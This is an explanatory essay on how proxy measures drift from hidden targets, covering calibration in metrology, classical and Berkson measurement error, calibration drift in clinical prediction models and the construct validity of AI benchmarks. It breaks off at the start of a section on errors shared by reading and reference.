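# How Proxy Measures Diverge from Hidden Targets: Measurement Error, Calibration Drift and Goodhart's Law

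## The hidden target, the reading and the reference

A proxy measure is an observable quantity that people use in place of one they cannot observe. For example, a doctor uses a blood pressure reading from one visit to estimate a patient's usual blood pressure, and an AI developer uses a score on a set of test questions to estimate how well a model reasons. People usually keep a proxy in line with its target by calibrating it, which means comparing its readings with reference values from a more trusted source. Readings can still diverge from the target because measurements contain errors, the relation between reading and target changes over time, and the reference may itself be wrong. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure also tends to stop tracking its target once people select or optimize on it. Metrology (the science of measurement), statistics, medicine and AI research have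 each developed their own vocabulary for these problems, which are more alike than the different terms suggest.

Suppose someone wants to know their ordinary body weight, which is roughly what they weigh undressed in the morning, averaged over a week or so. This is the hidden target, T. One afternoon they step on their bathroom scale, dressed, and it shows 71.8 kg, which is the reading, X. They then walk to a shop that keeps a scale for customers and weigh themselves in the same clothes. That scale shows 70.6 kg, which is the reference value, R. It counts as a reference only because they trust the shop's scale more than their own. They can calculate X − R, which is 1.2 kg, but nobody can calculate X − T because T is hidden.

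T is hard to define exactly, even in principle. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (OIML, 2012), or VIM, is the field's standard dictionary, maintained by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) and seven other bodies. It calls the quantity someone intends to measure the "measurand" and describes its true value as "in practice, unknowable". Part of the reason is that a definition always leaves something out, such as whether the week includes a holiday. Metrologists call the resulting vagueness definitional uncertainty, and no measurement of the quantity can have a smaller uncertainty than this. The VIM also gives the example of a steel rod whose length someone wants to know at 20 °C. In a room at 23 °C, even a perfect ruler gives the wrong answer because the rod has expanded, so the user has to apply a correction. The same problem arises when people weigh themselves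 dressed and after lunch.

### Two meanings of calibration

OIML defines calibration as an operation in two steps. The first step relates the values provided by measurement standards to an instrument's indications, with the uncertainties on both sides. The second uses that relation to turn later indications into measurement results. For the bathroom scale, the first step is noticing that a reading of 71.8 at home corresponds to 70.6 in the shop, and the second is sticking a "subtract 1.2" label on the scale. The comparison improves measurements only when someone uses it, although people often mistake the comparison alone for calibration.

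The tape leaves the scale unchanged. If the owner instead turns the wheel underneath until the display drops by 1.2 kg, that is adjustment. JCGM's *adjustment of a measuring system* defines this as a set of operations that make an instrument give prescribed indications for given values of the quantity. (The eight bodies write the VIM through JCGM, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology.) The owner has to calibrate the scale first to know how far to turn the wheel, and an instrument usually needs calibrating again after adjustment.

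A single comparison at 70 kg can't show whether a scale adds 1.2 kg to every reading or reads 1.7 per cent heavy throughout, because both faults produce almost the same reading at that weight. For a 20 kg child, the constant fault makes the reading 1.2 kg too high, while the proportional fault makes it about 0.3 kg too high. Subtracting 1.2 kg from the child's reading therefore gives the right weight if the fault is constant, but a weight nearly a kilogram too low if it is proportional.

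Ideally, we trust the shop's scale because an inspector checked it against test weights, a laboratory checked those weights against better ones, and so on up to a national standard of mass. A result with a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations has metrological traceability. Each link adds some uncertainty, so the shop's scale is always less certain than the national standard. OIML warns that traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose, or that nobody along the chain made a mistake.

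Measurement uncertainty is a non-negative number that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the available information. It is easily confused with error, which is the reading minus a reference value. An error has a sign, and a known error can be subtracted from the reading. Uncertainty describes what remains unknown, including doubt about the correction and the reference value. Suppose the home scale has a standard uncertainty (a standard deviation) of 0.3 kg and the shop's scale one of 0.1 kg. If their errors are independent, the difference between the two readings has a standard uncertainty of √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32 kg. The observed gap of 1.2 kg is almost four times that, so either the uncertainty of one of the scales is understated or the owner's weight changed on the way to the shop.

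The definition of uncertainty may still change. For the fourth edition of the VIM, metrologists proposed defining it as the doubt about the measurand's value that remains after a measurement. In a webinar poll of about 450 people in July 2025, two-thirds favoured the new wording, though half also wanted more justification for it. The working group then kept the old definition so that the draft could move forward, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). The draft of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* went to a ballot that ran from 21 April to 14 July 2026. Under either wording, uncertainty depends on what a person knows, so two people who know different things about the same scale can state different uncertainties without either being wrong.

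Forecasters use the word calibration in a different sense. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days to which they gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they use. A single forecast has no reference value of its own, because it either rains or it doesn't, and neither outcome equals 0.3. Only the frequency of rain over many days with the same forecast can serve as the reference.

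Forecasts that are calibrated in this sense can still differ in how useful they are. Suppose it rains on 300 of 1,000 days. One forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day. A second gives 90 per cent on 250 days, of which 225 are wet, and 10 per cent on the other 750, of which 75 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster's predictions help someone decide which days to take an umbrella.

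A known bias can be compatible with one sense of calibration but not the other. Metrologists consider a scale that reads 1.2 kg heavy calibrated once someone has measured the error and allows for it. A forecaster whose probabilities run 20 percentage points too high remains uncalibrated until the probabilities themselves change, even if other people know about the bias.

### Construct validity

People more or less agree on what T is for body weight. T is harder to define for intelligence, safety or reasoning, because these have no reference standard like the kilogram in which a chain of calibrations could end. Psychologists have long faced this problem, and they ask whether a score has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies this question to the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models.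 A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the ability in question.

From 46,114 conference papers, Bean and colleagues selected 445 that introduced a benchmark, and 29 reviewers coded them. Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions concerned contested notions such as harmlessness. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because agreement on the 46 papers coded twice averaged only 0.52 after allowing for chance, where 1 would be perfect. Still, the share using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests would remain low unless many papers were miscoded. The sample also stops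 at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, as their worked example. The target is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the reading is the share of answers that match the key exactly. A model can lose points by misreading a question or making an arithmetic mistake. It can also gain points because the questions, or close relatives of them, were in its training data, and models do score markedly lower on new problems of the same kind. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but that using it as a measure of logical reasoning needs more argument. So the same X can be a good proxy for one T and a doubtful proxy for another, and it makes little sense to call a score valid without saying for which claim.

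Some of this can be tested without observing T. Scores with the same name should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and scores with different names should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this on answers from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One case is BBQ, a question set whose accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question cannot be answered. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that merely reasons badly. The ranking of models on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average correlations differed by 0.15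 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

Desai and colleagues also asked whether benchmarks resemble each other because they share a concept or because they share a scoring format. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, format predicted similarity more strongly than concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they defined format only by whether a benchmark uses a judge (an AI model that scores another model's outputs), its coefficient rose to 0.526 and concept no longer predicted similarity. One possible reason is shared error, since judges may have the same biases on every benchmark they score. Another is that writing a free answer takes a different skill from picking an option. The correlations cannot separate these explanations, and they do not adjust for a general ability that may raise some models' scores on every benchmark. Weak agreement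 also does not prove bad measurement. Safety benchmarks agreed poorly with each other, perhaps because "safety" covers several different things.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose now that X measures the right thing, but with error. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* lists laboratories, people's reports about themselves and instruments as possible sources of error. It also lists taking a single measurement of something that fluctuates when the usual level is what matters, which is a large source of error for the bathroom scale.

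Metrologists classify measurement error by how it behaves when a measurement is repeated. If the owner steps on the scale ten times, the systematic error stays the same or changes predictably, while the random error varies unpredictably. Averaging the ten readings cuts the standard deviation of the random error to about a third but does not reduce the systematic error. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* makes the same distinction for whole studies: systematic error would remain in an infinitely large study, while a bigger study reduces random error. A bigger study does reduce sampling error, but random error in the readings themselves can still bias the slope of a fitted line, however large the study is.

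Say that researchers want to know how some outcome Y, perhaps blood pressure, rises with body weight, and that the truth is a straight line:

Y = α + βT + u

β is the effect they want to estimate, and u is everything else that affects Y, independent of weight and of the errors in measuring it. They have X, so they regress Y on X. If the scale adds 1.2 kg to everybody, all the points shift sideways by the same distance, which changes the intercept but leaves the slope at β. If the scale reads 10 per cent heavy, the points also spread out sideways, and the slope becomes β/1.1, about 9 per cent too small. Both errors are systematic, but only the proportional one biases the estimate of the effect.

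### Classical error and reliability

The standard model of random error, which statisticians call classical, is

X = T + e

where e averages zero, has a constant variance and is independent of T. The slope of the line that best fits Y to X is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Substituting the two equations gives

cov(X, Y) / var(X) = cov(T + e, α + βT + u) / var(T + e) = β × var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

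The covariance on top keeps only the β var(T) term, because e has nothing to do with Y. The variance underneath picks up var(e) in full. So the researchers get β times a fraction,

reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

which is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from the target. If the targets have variance 100 and the errors variance 25, the reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. An effect that is really 2 comes out as 1.6, a fifth too small. A study ten times the size would find 1.6 again, with a narrower interval around it.

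The same fraction governs what a single reading implies. Given X, the best straight-line guess at T is

mean + 0.8 × (X − mean)

so a reading 30 above the mean implies a target 24 above it. The other 6 are, on average, error: readings that far out come disproportionately from people whose errors happened to push them outward. (This is also why anyone who selects on a noisy score gets less than the score promised.) The 24 is an average too. The variance of T that remains once X is known is 100 × (1 − 0.8) = 20, a standard deviation of about 4.5, so if targets and errors follow normal distributions a target anywhere from 15 to 33 above the mean would be unsurprising.

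This shrinkage is fairly benign when it is the only problem. A true slope of zero stays zero after multiplication by 0.8, so classical error in a single exposure does not produce false alarms. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* states that in nutrition research such error moves the estimate towards zero and reduces the test's power to detect a real effect, but the test remains valid. For small effects, detecting the same effect with the same power takes about 1/0.8 times as many people, or a quarter more.

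The direction of the bias from measurement error depends, among other things, on which variable has the error and on whether errors in several variables are correlated. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* describes as a common misconception the idea that noisy measurement only hides effects, so that any effect found despite the noise must be at least as large as it looks.

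A small calculation shows how the rule fails. Suppose coffee has no effect on a disease score, smoking raises the score by 1 per standard deviation, and the correlation between the two habits is 0.5. If both habits are measured perfectly, a regression that includes both gives coefficients of 0 for coffee and 1 for smoking. If the smoking measure has a reliability of only 0.8 and coffee is still measured perfectly, the coefficients become 0.125 for coffee and 0.75 for smoking. Adjusting for the noisy measure removes only part of smoking's effect, and coffee picks up some of the rest because it is correlated with smoking. In a large enough sample, the coffee coefficient will be highly statistically significant.

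### Berkson error

Airlines do not usually weigh their passengers. They assign each adult a standard weight, and the true weights scatter around it. Here the reading is the fixed point and the target does the varying:

T = X + e

with e averaging zero and independent of X. This is Berkson error. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* puts the contrast in terms of expected values. Under classical error the expected reading, for a given true value, is the true value. Under Berkson error the expected true value, for a given reading, is the reading. As *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* describes, it arises when researchers give every member of a group the same approximate value, usually the group's average. Studies of hazards at work do this routinely with job exposure matrices, the group-based substitutes for individual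 measurement that *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* takes as its starting point: every welder, say, gets the typical exposure of a welder.

One might expect such a crude reading to do more damage to a slope than a noisy individual measurement. For a straight line it does none. Putting X + e in place of T gives

Y = α + β(X + e) + u = α + βX + (βe + u)

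Everything in the last bracket is unrelated to X, so it acts as ordinary scatter around a line with slope β. In the earlier formula, the numerator cov(X, Y) is β var(X) and the denominator is var(X), so the ratio is exactly β. The error doesn't enter the denominator because it isn't part of the readings. The researchers do lose precision, since the error adds β² var(e) to the variance around the line.

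This result holds only if the assigned values are the true averages of their groups and the relation is linear. If someone estimated the typical exposure of welders from six welders, that estimate has its own error, which behaves more like the classical kind. In a logistic regression, where the outcome is yes or no and the relation is curved, averaging over e changes the curve's shape, so the estimated slope may be wrong.

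A reading 30 above the mean implies a target 24 above it in the classical example and 30 above it under Berkson error. The readings alone don't show which model applies. To tell, one has to know whether somebody measured each person imprecisely or assigned each person a group's value.

### Differential error

The errors discussed so far were unrelated to the outcome. Error is differential when it depends on the outcome or on the group a person belongs to, and it can then produce an apparent effect where none exists. The usual example is memory, because people with a disease have had more reason than healthy people to go over their past. Suppose a solvent has no effect on a disease, and 20 per cent of both the sick and the healthy once worked with it. If the sick remember 95 per cent of such exposures and the healthy 70 per cent, then 19 per cent of the sick and 14 per cent of the healthy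 will report exposure. The odds ratio will be 1.44 instead of 1.

Forgetting distorts the odds ratio less when it is equal in both groups. If 40 per cent of the sick and 20 per cent of the healthy were exposed, the true odds ratio is 2.67. If 70 per cent of the exposed people in each group remember their exposure, the reported figures are 28 and 14 per cent, and the odds ratio falls to 2.39, which understates the association but keeps its direction. According to EFSA, misclassification that is the same for sick and healthy people usually, though not always, biases results towards no effect.

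Differential error also occurs in benchmarks. Bean and colleagues warn that complicated instructions can lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores. A reasoning benchmark with elaborate formatting rules will then exaggerate the gap in reasoning ability between them, and adding more questions of the same sort will not correct this.

### What agreement with a reference is worth

The remedies for all these errors lean on a comparison of some kind, and a comparison needs a reference value. References have errors as well. Write the reading as X = T + e and the reference as R = T + r. Subtracting one from the other gives

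X − R = e − r

and T has dropped out. What the owner of the bathroom scale learned in the shop was the difference between two errors. If r is small, that difference is nearly the error of the home scale, and the trip was worth making. If e and r are large and equal, the difference is zero and the two scales agree perfectly.

Shared errors also raise the correlation between reading and reference without making either a better measure of the target. Suppose the target variance is again 100 and the reading X and reference R each have an error variance of 25. If the errors are independent, X and R correlate at 0.8, which is the reliability of each. If 15 of the 25 units of error variance come from a source that affects both alike, the correlation rises to 115/125, or 0.92, though each measure tracks T only as well as before. Similarly, OIML notes that when the errors of two measurements have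 a positive covariance, the uncertainty of their difference decreases.

Agreement with R is evidence about T only to the extent that R tracks T. The owner of the scale was dressed for both weighings. If the clothes weigh 1.5 kg, both X and R include that 1.5 kg. Subtracting 1.2 kg from the display makes the two scales agree, but on a number still at least 1.5 kg above the one the owner wanted. A better shop scale or a longer chain of calibrations behind it would not reveal this error, because every calibration in the chain concerns the mass on the platform, while the target is the mass of the person.

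## How a calibration goes out of date

A year after the trip to the shop, the "subtract 1.2" label on the bathroom scale may no longer be right. The scale itself may have changed, perhaps because its spring has weakened. Metrologists call this instrumental drift. According to isobudgets' *How to Calculate Drift Uncertainty*, which paraphrases the VIM, the term excludes changes in the measured quantity.

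The relation between proxy and target can change too. In January the owner wears a heavier coat and boots, so the same body puts more mass on the platform. The reference changes if the shop replaces or adjusts its scale. The target can also change, for example if a kidney specialist tells the owner to track dry weight instead, which leaves out the excess fluid that failing kidneys have not removed. Outside metrology, people call all four kinds of change "drift".

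### The ambiguity of the residual

The obvious check is to go back to the shop and find the residual, which is the calibrated reading (the display minus 1.2 kg) minus the reference value. Just after calibration, the residual was zero. The table shows how several different changes, each of 3 kg, would affect it, with all errors measured relative to the day of calibration.

| What has changed | Error of calibrated reading (kg) | Error of reference (kg) | Residual (kg) |
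|---|---|---|---|
| Home scale reads 3 kg higher | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Shop's scale reads 3 kg lower | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Both scales read 3 kg higher | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Clothes are 3 kg heavier at both weighings | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Target becomes dry weight, which is 3 kg lower | +3 | +3 | 0 |

A residual of +3 kg has at least two possible explanations. If the home scale now reads 3 kg higher than it used to, the owner should change the label to "subtract 4.2". If the shop's scale now reads 3 kg lower, the old label is still right, and changing it would make every later corrected reading 3 kg too low. A residual of zero doesn't rule out drift, because both scales could have drifted by the same amount.

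The residual is only the net change, after subtracting any change in the reference. If the home scale's readings have drifted up by 5 kg and the shop scale's by 2 kg, the residual is also +3 kg. The choice of reference determines which changes affect the residual. If the reference value had come from a nurse who weighs patients undressed, the winter clothes would have produced a residual of +3 kg instead of zero. To separate the causes, the owner needs another check, such as weighing a dumbbell whose mass has certainly not changed.

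### How soon to recalibrate

For the instrument itself, there is a simple way to estimate how long a calibration lasts. *Determining the Optimal Calibration Interval* treats drift as the accumulated effect of many random shocks. If the shocks are independent and average zero, the error follows a random walk, and the variances of the shocks add up:

error variance after time t = variance at calibration + rate × t

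Suppose the variance is 4 just after calibration and grows by 1 a month, and the user can tolerate a standard error of 4, which is a variance of 16. After t months the variance is 4 + t, so recalibration is due after 12 months. The standard error starts at 2 and reaches about 3.2 after six months and 4 after a year. Cutting the initial variance from 4 to 1 through more careful calibration extends the interval only to 15 months, whereas using an instrument whose variance grows half as fast extends it to 24.

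If errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 4 at the end of the year, there is a 32 per cent chance that the error is then larger than 4 in either direction. The chance that it has been larger than 4 at some point during the year is about 60 per cent if the drift is continuous. If even one error that large is unacceptable, the interval between calibrations needs to be shorter. *Stochastic and Reactive Methods* applies this stricter criterion to clocks, using the probability that a clock has stayed within 30 nanoseconds of the correct time since it was synchronised.

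The calculation misleads when the shocks don't average zero. A steady rise of 0.5 a month adds up to 6 in a year, while the formula still gives a standard error of 4. It also misleads when drift comes in sudden steps. If someone drops the scale the day after calibration, it may be badly wrong for the next twelve months. Some wear depends on use, so a shop scale that weighs 200 people a day wears faster than one in a bathroom. For that kind of wear, t should count weighings rather than months.

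The other three sources of drift are even less likely to produce small independent shocks. A hospital may adopt a new treatment within weeks, and an official definition can change overnight.

### Calibration intercept and slope

Clinical risk models provide some of the best evidence on drift, because hospitals record patients' outcomes, which researchers can compare with the predictions years later. These models are formulas that use a patient's age, diagnoses and test results to estimate a probability, such as the probability of dying in hospital. The reading is the predicted probability, and the reference is the share of similar patients who died.

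A formula can go out of date when hospitals change how they measure its inputs. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) cites nine real examples in which a changed measurement procedure led to miscalibration. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that even an improved procedure can have this effect. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.8, the right weight for the noisy readings was 1.6. If a hospital then buys a perfect instrument, the right weight becomes 2, and a model that still uses 1.6 gives predictions that are too close to the average.

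Two numbers describe the commonest forms of miscalibration. Statisticians first convert each predicted probability p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and then fit a line to the outcomes of new patients:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log odds

Here a is the calibration intercept and b is the calibration slope. For a calibrated model, a is 0 and b is 1. If b is 1 and a is −0.2, the model overstates everyone's risk, and the actual odds are 0.82 times the predicted odds. A predicted risk of 50 per cent then corresponds to an actual risk of 45 per cent, and a predicted risk of 10 per cent to an actual risk of 8.3 per cent.

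If a is 0 and the slope b is 0.5, the predictions are too extreme. Only 75 per cent of the patients with a predicted risk of 90 per cent have the outcome, and 25 per cent of those with a predicted risk of 10 per cent do. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough.

The intercept is easy to misread when the slope is far from 1. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* reports on two models that researchers developed with patients from 2013–2021 and applied unchanged to patients from 2022–2024. For completing the treatment, the slope was 1.06 and the intercept −0.25, and the model predicted too many completions (66.9 per cent against an observed 62.4), as the negative intercept suggests. For dropping out early, the model predicted slightly too few dropouts (5.9 per cent against an observed 6.9), although its intercept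 of −0.917 looks like severe overprediction if one ignores the slope of 0.595. For this reason, some researchers fix the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept, or compare the average prediction with the observed rate.

A poor calibration slope can have causes other than drift. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model with a slope of 0.58 in 152 later patients, although they closely resembled the 928 patients in the development data. A likely explanation is overfitting, in which a model fits noise in its development data and so gives overly extreme predictions for new patients. If so, the model was never calibrated for new patients.

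### Why ranking can stay good

Intercept and slope concern calibration. Researchers usually also report discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients. They measure it with the c-statistic. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome got a higher predicted risk than one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

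The c-statistic depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose a model gives two patients risks of 2 and 8 per cent when their real risks are 1 and 4 per cent. Both predictions are twice too high, but the order is right. The c-statistic also does not change if a constant is added to all the predicted log odds, or if they are all multiplied by the same positive number. A model can therefore become badly miscalibrated without losing discrimination.

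This does little harm if a hospital uses the model only to decide whom to see first, but it matters when a decision depends on the risk itself. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who recommends a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10 per cent. If the model overstates the risk, many patients will have unnecessary biopsies, however well it ranks them.

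### Overprediction in heart surgery and kidney injury

The EuroSCORE model predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) examined its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. According to a summary by Van Calster and colleagues, 4.1 per cent of patients died at the start of the period, while the average predicted risk was 5.6 per cent. By the end, 2.8 per cent died and the average prediction was 7.6 per cent. Predicted mortality had risen from 1.4 times to 2.7 times actual mortality. The c-statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

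The gap between predicted and actual mortality widened as patients' scores rose and deaths became rarer. Scores rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Hickey and colleagues suggested that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. If so, the same improvements both lowered mortality and raised the predictions.

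An ageing population can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between predicted and actual mortality also widened within age groups. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers British operations from 2002 to 2016. Among patients aged 70–79, the average EuroSCORE prediction rose from 7.9 to 10.6 per cent while mortality fell from 5.1 to 3.0 per cent. Among those aged 80 or over, the prediction rose only slightly, from 14.2 to 15.0 per cent, while mortality halved from 8.9 to 4.4 per cent.

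The old model would have misled anyone who used it to compare hospitals. In the last year of Hickey and colleagues' data, a hospital with exactly average patients and average mortality would have appeared to prevent over 60 per cent of its expected deaths. Jenkins and colleagues note that the revised model, EuroSCORE II, came out in 2012, some 13 years after the original, and that a new model is already somewhat out of date when it is published. If the outcome has become steadily more common over five years of data collection, a model with fixed coefficients is calibrated to the middle of that period.

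In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) examined whether some kinds of model hold up better over time than others. They built seven models to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital, using 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, and tested them on admissions from each of the following nine years. All seven maintained their discrimination, with c-statistics of roughly 0.75, but increasingly overpredicted the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent.

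The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network, two flexible machine-learning methods. Davis and colleagues linked the general overprediction to the falling injury rate, and the differences between methods to changes in how strongly individual predictors were associated with injury.

Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), made the same comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission. There the differences between methods were related to changes in the mix of patients. One plausible mechanism is that a simple model fits well only where most of its original patients were. If it fits a straight line to a curve, its errors grow as more patients fall at the ends of the line, even if the curve stays the same. Flexibility isn't the only protection, though, since a logistic regression with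 a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest.

### Level and structural drift

The falling injury rate is an example of what Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, call level drift, and the shifting associations are an example of what they call structural drift. In level drift, the overall risk changes but the predictors' relative weights stay correct, so re-estimating one constant repairs the model. In structural drift, the weights change too, so re-estimating one constant isn't enough.

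Liberski and colleagues looked for both in 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in southern Poland between 2010 and 2020. They divided the admissions by date into five equal groups and tested whether the association between each of 48 patient characteristics and death in intensive care had changed. After correction for multiple testing, 22 of the associations had changed. For example, the odds ratio for death associated with circulatory failure on admission rose from 2.99 in the first group to 4.80 in the last.

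Much of this movement probably came from a changing population. The odds ratio for cancer fell from 0.96 to 0.46 while a regional cancer unit contributed more and more admissions and the number of participating units fell from 29 to 15. When Liberski and colleagues adjusted for the treating unit, the change for cancer was no longer significant. Only six characteristics still showed significant change after both this adjustment and a separate one for the other recorded characteristics.

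Liberski and colleagues then combined 37 characteristics in one model. They fitted it to the first group and tested it on the second, refitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The c-statistic never fell below 0.75 in the new patients, and the calibration slopes ranged from 0.99 to 1.19. In the last group, however, the intercept was −0.204, and the model predicted that 44.4 per cent would die when 40.5 per cent did. Although many individual associations had changed, the fitted model showed mainly level drift. They attribute this to changes that partly offset each other.

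The result is useful but limited. The calibration slope is one number for the whole model, so it can stay near 1 even if some weights have become too large and others too small. In the fitted model, the associations of 15 of the 37 characteristics did differ between periods. Liberski and colleagues also refitted the model before every test, so each test looked ahead only one period, at most about three years. They say their data do not show a need to rebuild such a model within ten years, but how a model from 2010 would have done in 2020 remains unknown.

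Mortality in the registry also changed unevenly. It stayed between 42.7 and 45.3 per cent in the first four groups, which cover six years, and then dropped to 40.5 per cent. Anyone who had estimated a monthly rate of drift from those six years would probably have scheduled the next check too late.

There is also evidence of structural drift in heart surgery. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let the weights of the risk factors change over time. The weight for the urgency of the operation stayed fairly stable, while poor left ventricular function and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than the fixed model assumed. These changes were not visible in EuroSCORE's c-statistic, which had stayed steady.

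A c-statistic, however, can fall even when the weights are still right, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median c-statistic was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics removed about a third of that drop.

### Level drift with an uncertain cause

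When changing one constant repairs a model, the cause is sometimes clearly a change in the underlying risk. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, followed a model that predicted whether patients in a New York hospital group would survive 28 days with COVID-19. Survival was 77.0 per cent among the patients they used to develop and first test the model, and 89.1 per cent among later ones. The c-statistic barely changed, from 0.772 to 0.758, but the average gap between predicted and observed survival grew from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points. Part of that increase may reflect differences between hospitals rather than change over time, because the 4.7-point gap was measured at one hospital and the 11.9-point gap across all twelve.

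Repeatedly re-estimating only the intercept reduced the gap to 2.1 points, and re-estimating the slope as well reduced it to 1.6. The drift was therefore mostly in the overall level of risk, which new treatments, vaccines and virus variants could easily explain. With other models, doctors may change that level by acting on the predictions and preventing some of the deaths.

The Silesian figures are less clear-cut, because the reference also changed. Liberski and colleagues could not confirm what the general outcome code meant in 921 records, all from two units. They counted these patients as survivors, and 756 of them were in the last group. If about 200 of the 756 had died, that would account for the whole gap between predicted and observed mortality in that group. This is unlikely, since the other fields in those records all indicate survival. Those fields were needed because a change in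 coding and a real fall in mortality would have produced the same calibration intercept.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) could not settle the question for lending in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*. They trained models on loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. The default rate was 15.6 per cent for the 2013 loans and 23.3 per cent for the 2016 loans. The models ranked borrowers as well as before, though never very well (c-statistics of 0.61 to 0.66). Their predicted default rates were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, and shifting the intercept reduced this error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points.

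Borrowers may have become riskier, but the public dataset contains only loans whose outcome was settled by some undocumented date. A loan that defaults early is settled early, while one repaid on schedule can run for years. Many good loans from 2016 may therefore be missing, which would raise the default rate even if borrowers had not changed. Shoeibi and colleagues also tested their method by artificially altering the outcomes. It responded clearly only to the largest alteration, which changed 9.2 per cent of the labels, so smaller structural drift could also have been present.

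## When a different observer sets the reference

Hospitals correct a drifting risk model by refitting it to newer patient records, and the owner of the bathroom scale corrects a drifting display by going back to the shop. Both repairs carry the reference value, including any errors in it, into the reading. The person who supplies R often isn't the one who wants to know T, and may make different mistakes, see less of what happened, or have another quantity in mind.

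### What fitting to a reference recovers

Suppose someone has collected many readings, each paired with a reference value, and wants a rule f that predicts R from X. The rule with the smallest average squared error gives, for every reading, the average of the reference values that go with it. If R = T + r, where r is the error of the reference, then

f(X) = E[R | X] = E[T | X] + E[r | X]

where E[R | X] means the expected value of R among all cases with the reading X. The first term on the right is the best guess at the target, which is what the user wants. The second is the observer's average error at that reading. More data bring the fitted rule closer to the sum of the two, but do nothing to shrink the second.

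If the shop's scale reads 2 kg heavy, the label will make the home scale read 2 kg heavy too, whether it is based on ten comparisons or ten thousand. Further weighings at the same shop will seem to confirm the label. The same problem arises when the people who labelled a machine-learning model's training examples also labelled the held-out examples that developers use to test it.

Random errors in the reference do much less harm. If r averages zero at every reading, the second term vanishes and the fit recovers E[T | X], even if the individual reference values are poor. Suppose X determines T exactly and each reference value is off by about 10 units at random. The average of 100 reference values at the same reading is then off by only about 1. A fitted rule can therefore be more accurate than the observer it was fitted to, but fitting removes only the errors that average out.

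When the reference is a yes-or-no judgement, the fitted model predicts the probability that the observer says yes. Suppose doctors miss 40 per cent of the cases of some disease in women and none in men, and never diagnose it in a healthy person. If a man and a woman each have a real risk of 50 per cent, a model that uses sex as an input will predict 50 per cent for him and 30 per cent for her. The model is perfectly calibrated against the doctors' diagnoses for both sexes. Anyone who knew the miss rates could correct for them, but the readings and diagnoses alone aren't enough to work them out.

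### Errors that reading and reference share

Nutrition researchers face this problem when they try to correct for measurement error. In large studies, people report their diet on a food frequency questionnaire, which asks how often they usually eat each food on a list. To estimate how much the questionnaire's errors weaken an apparent effect, researchers also measure some participants' diets with a more trusted method. *Using surrogate biomarkers to improve measurement error models in nutritional epidemiology* describes the standard correction, regression calibration, which replaces each reading with the expected true value given that reading.

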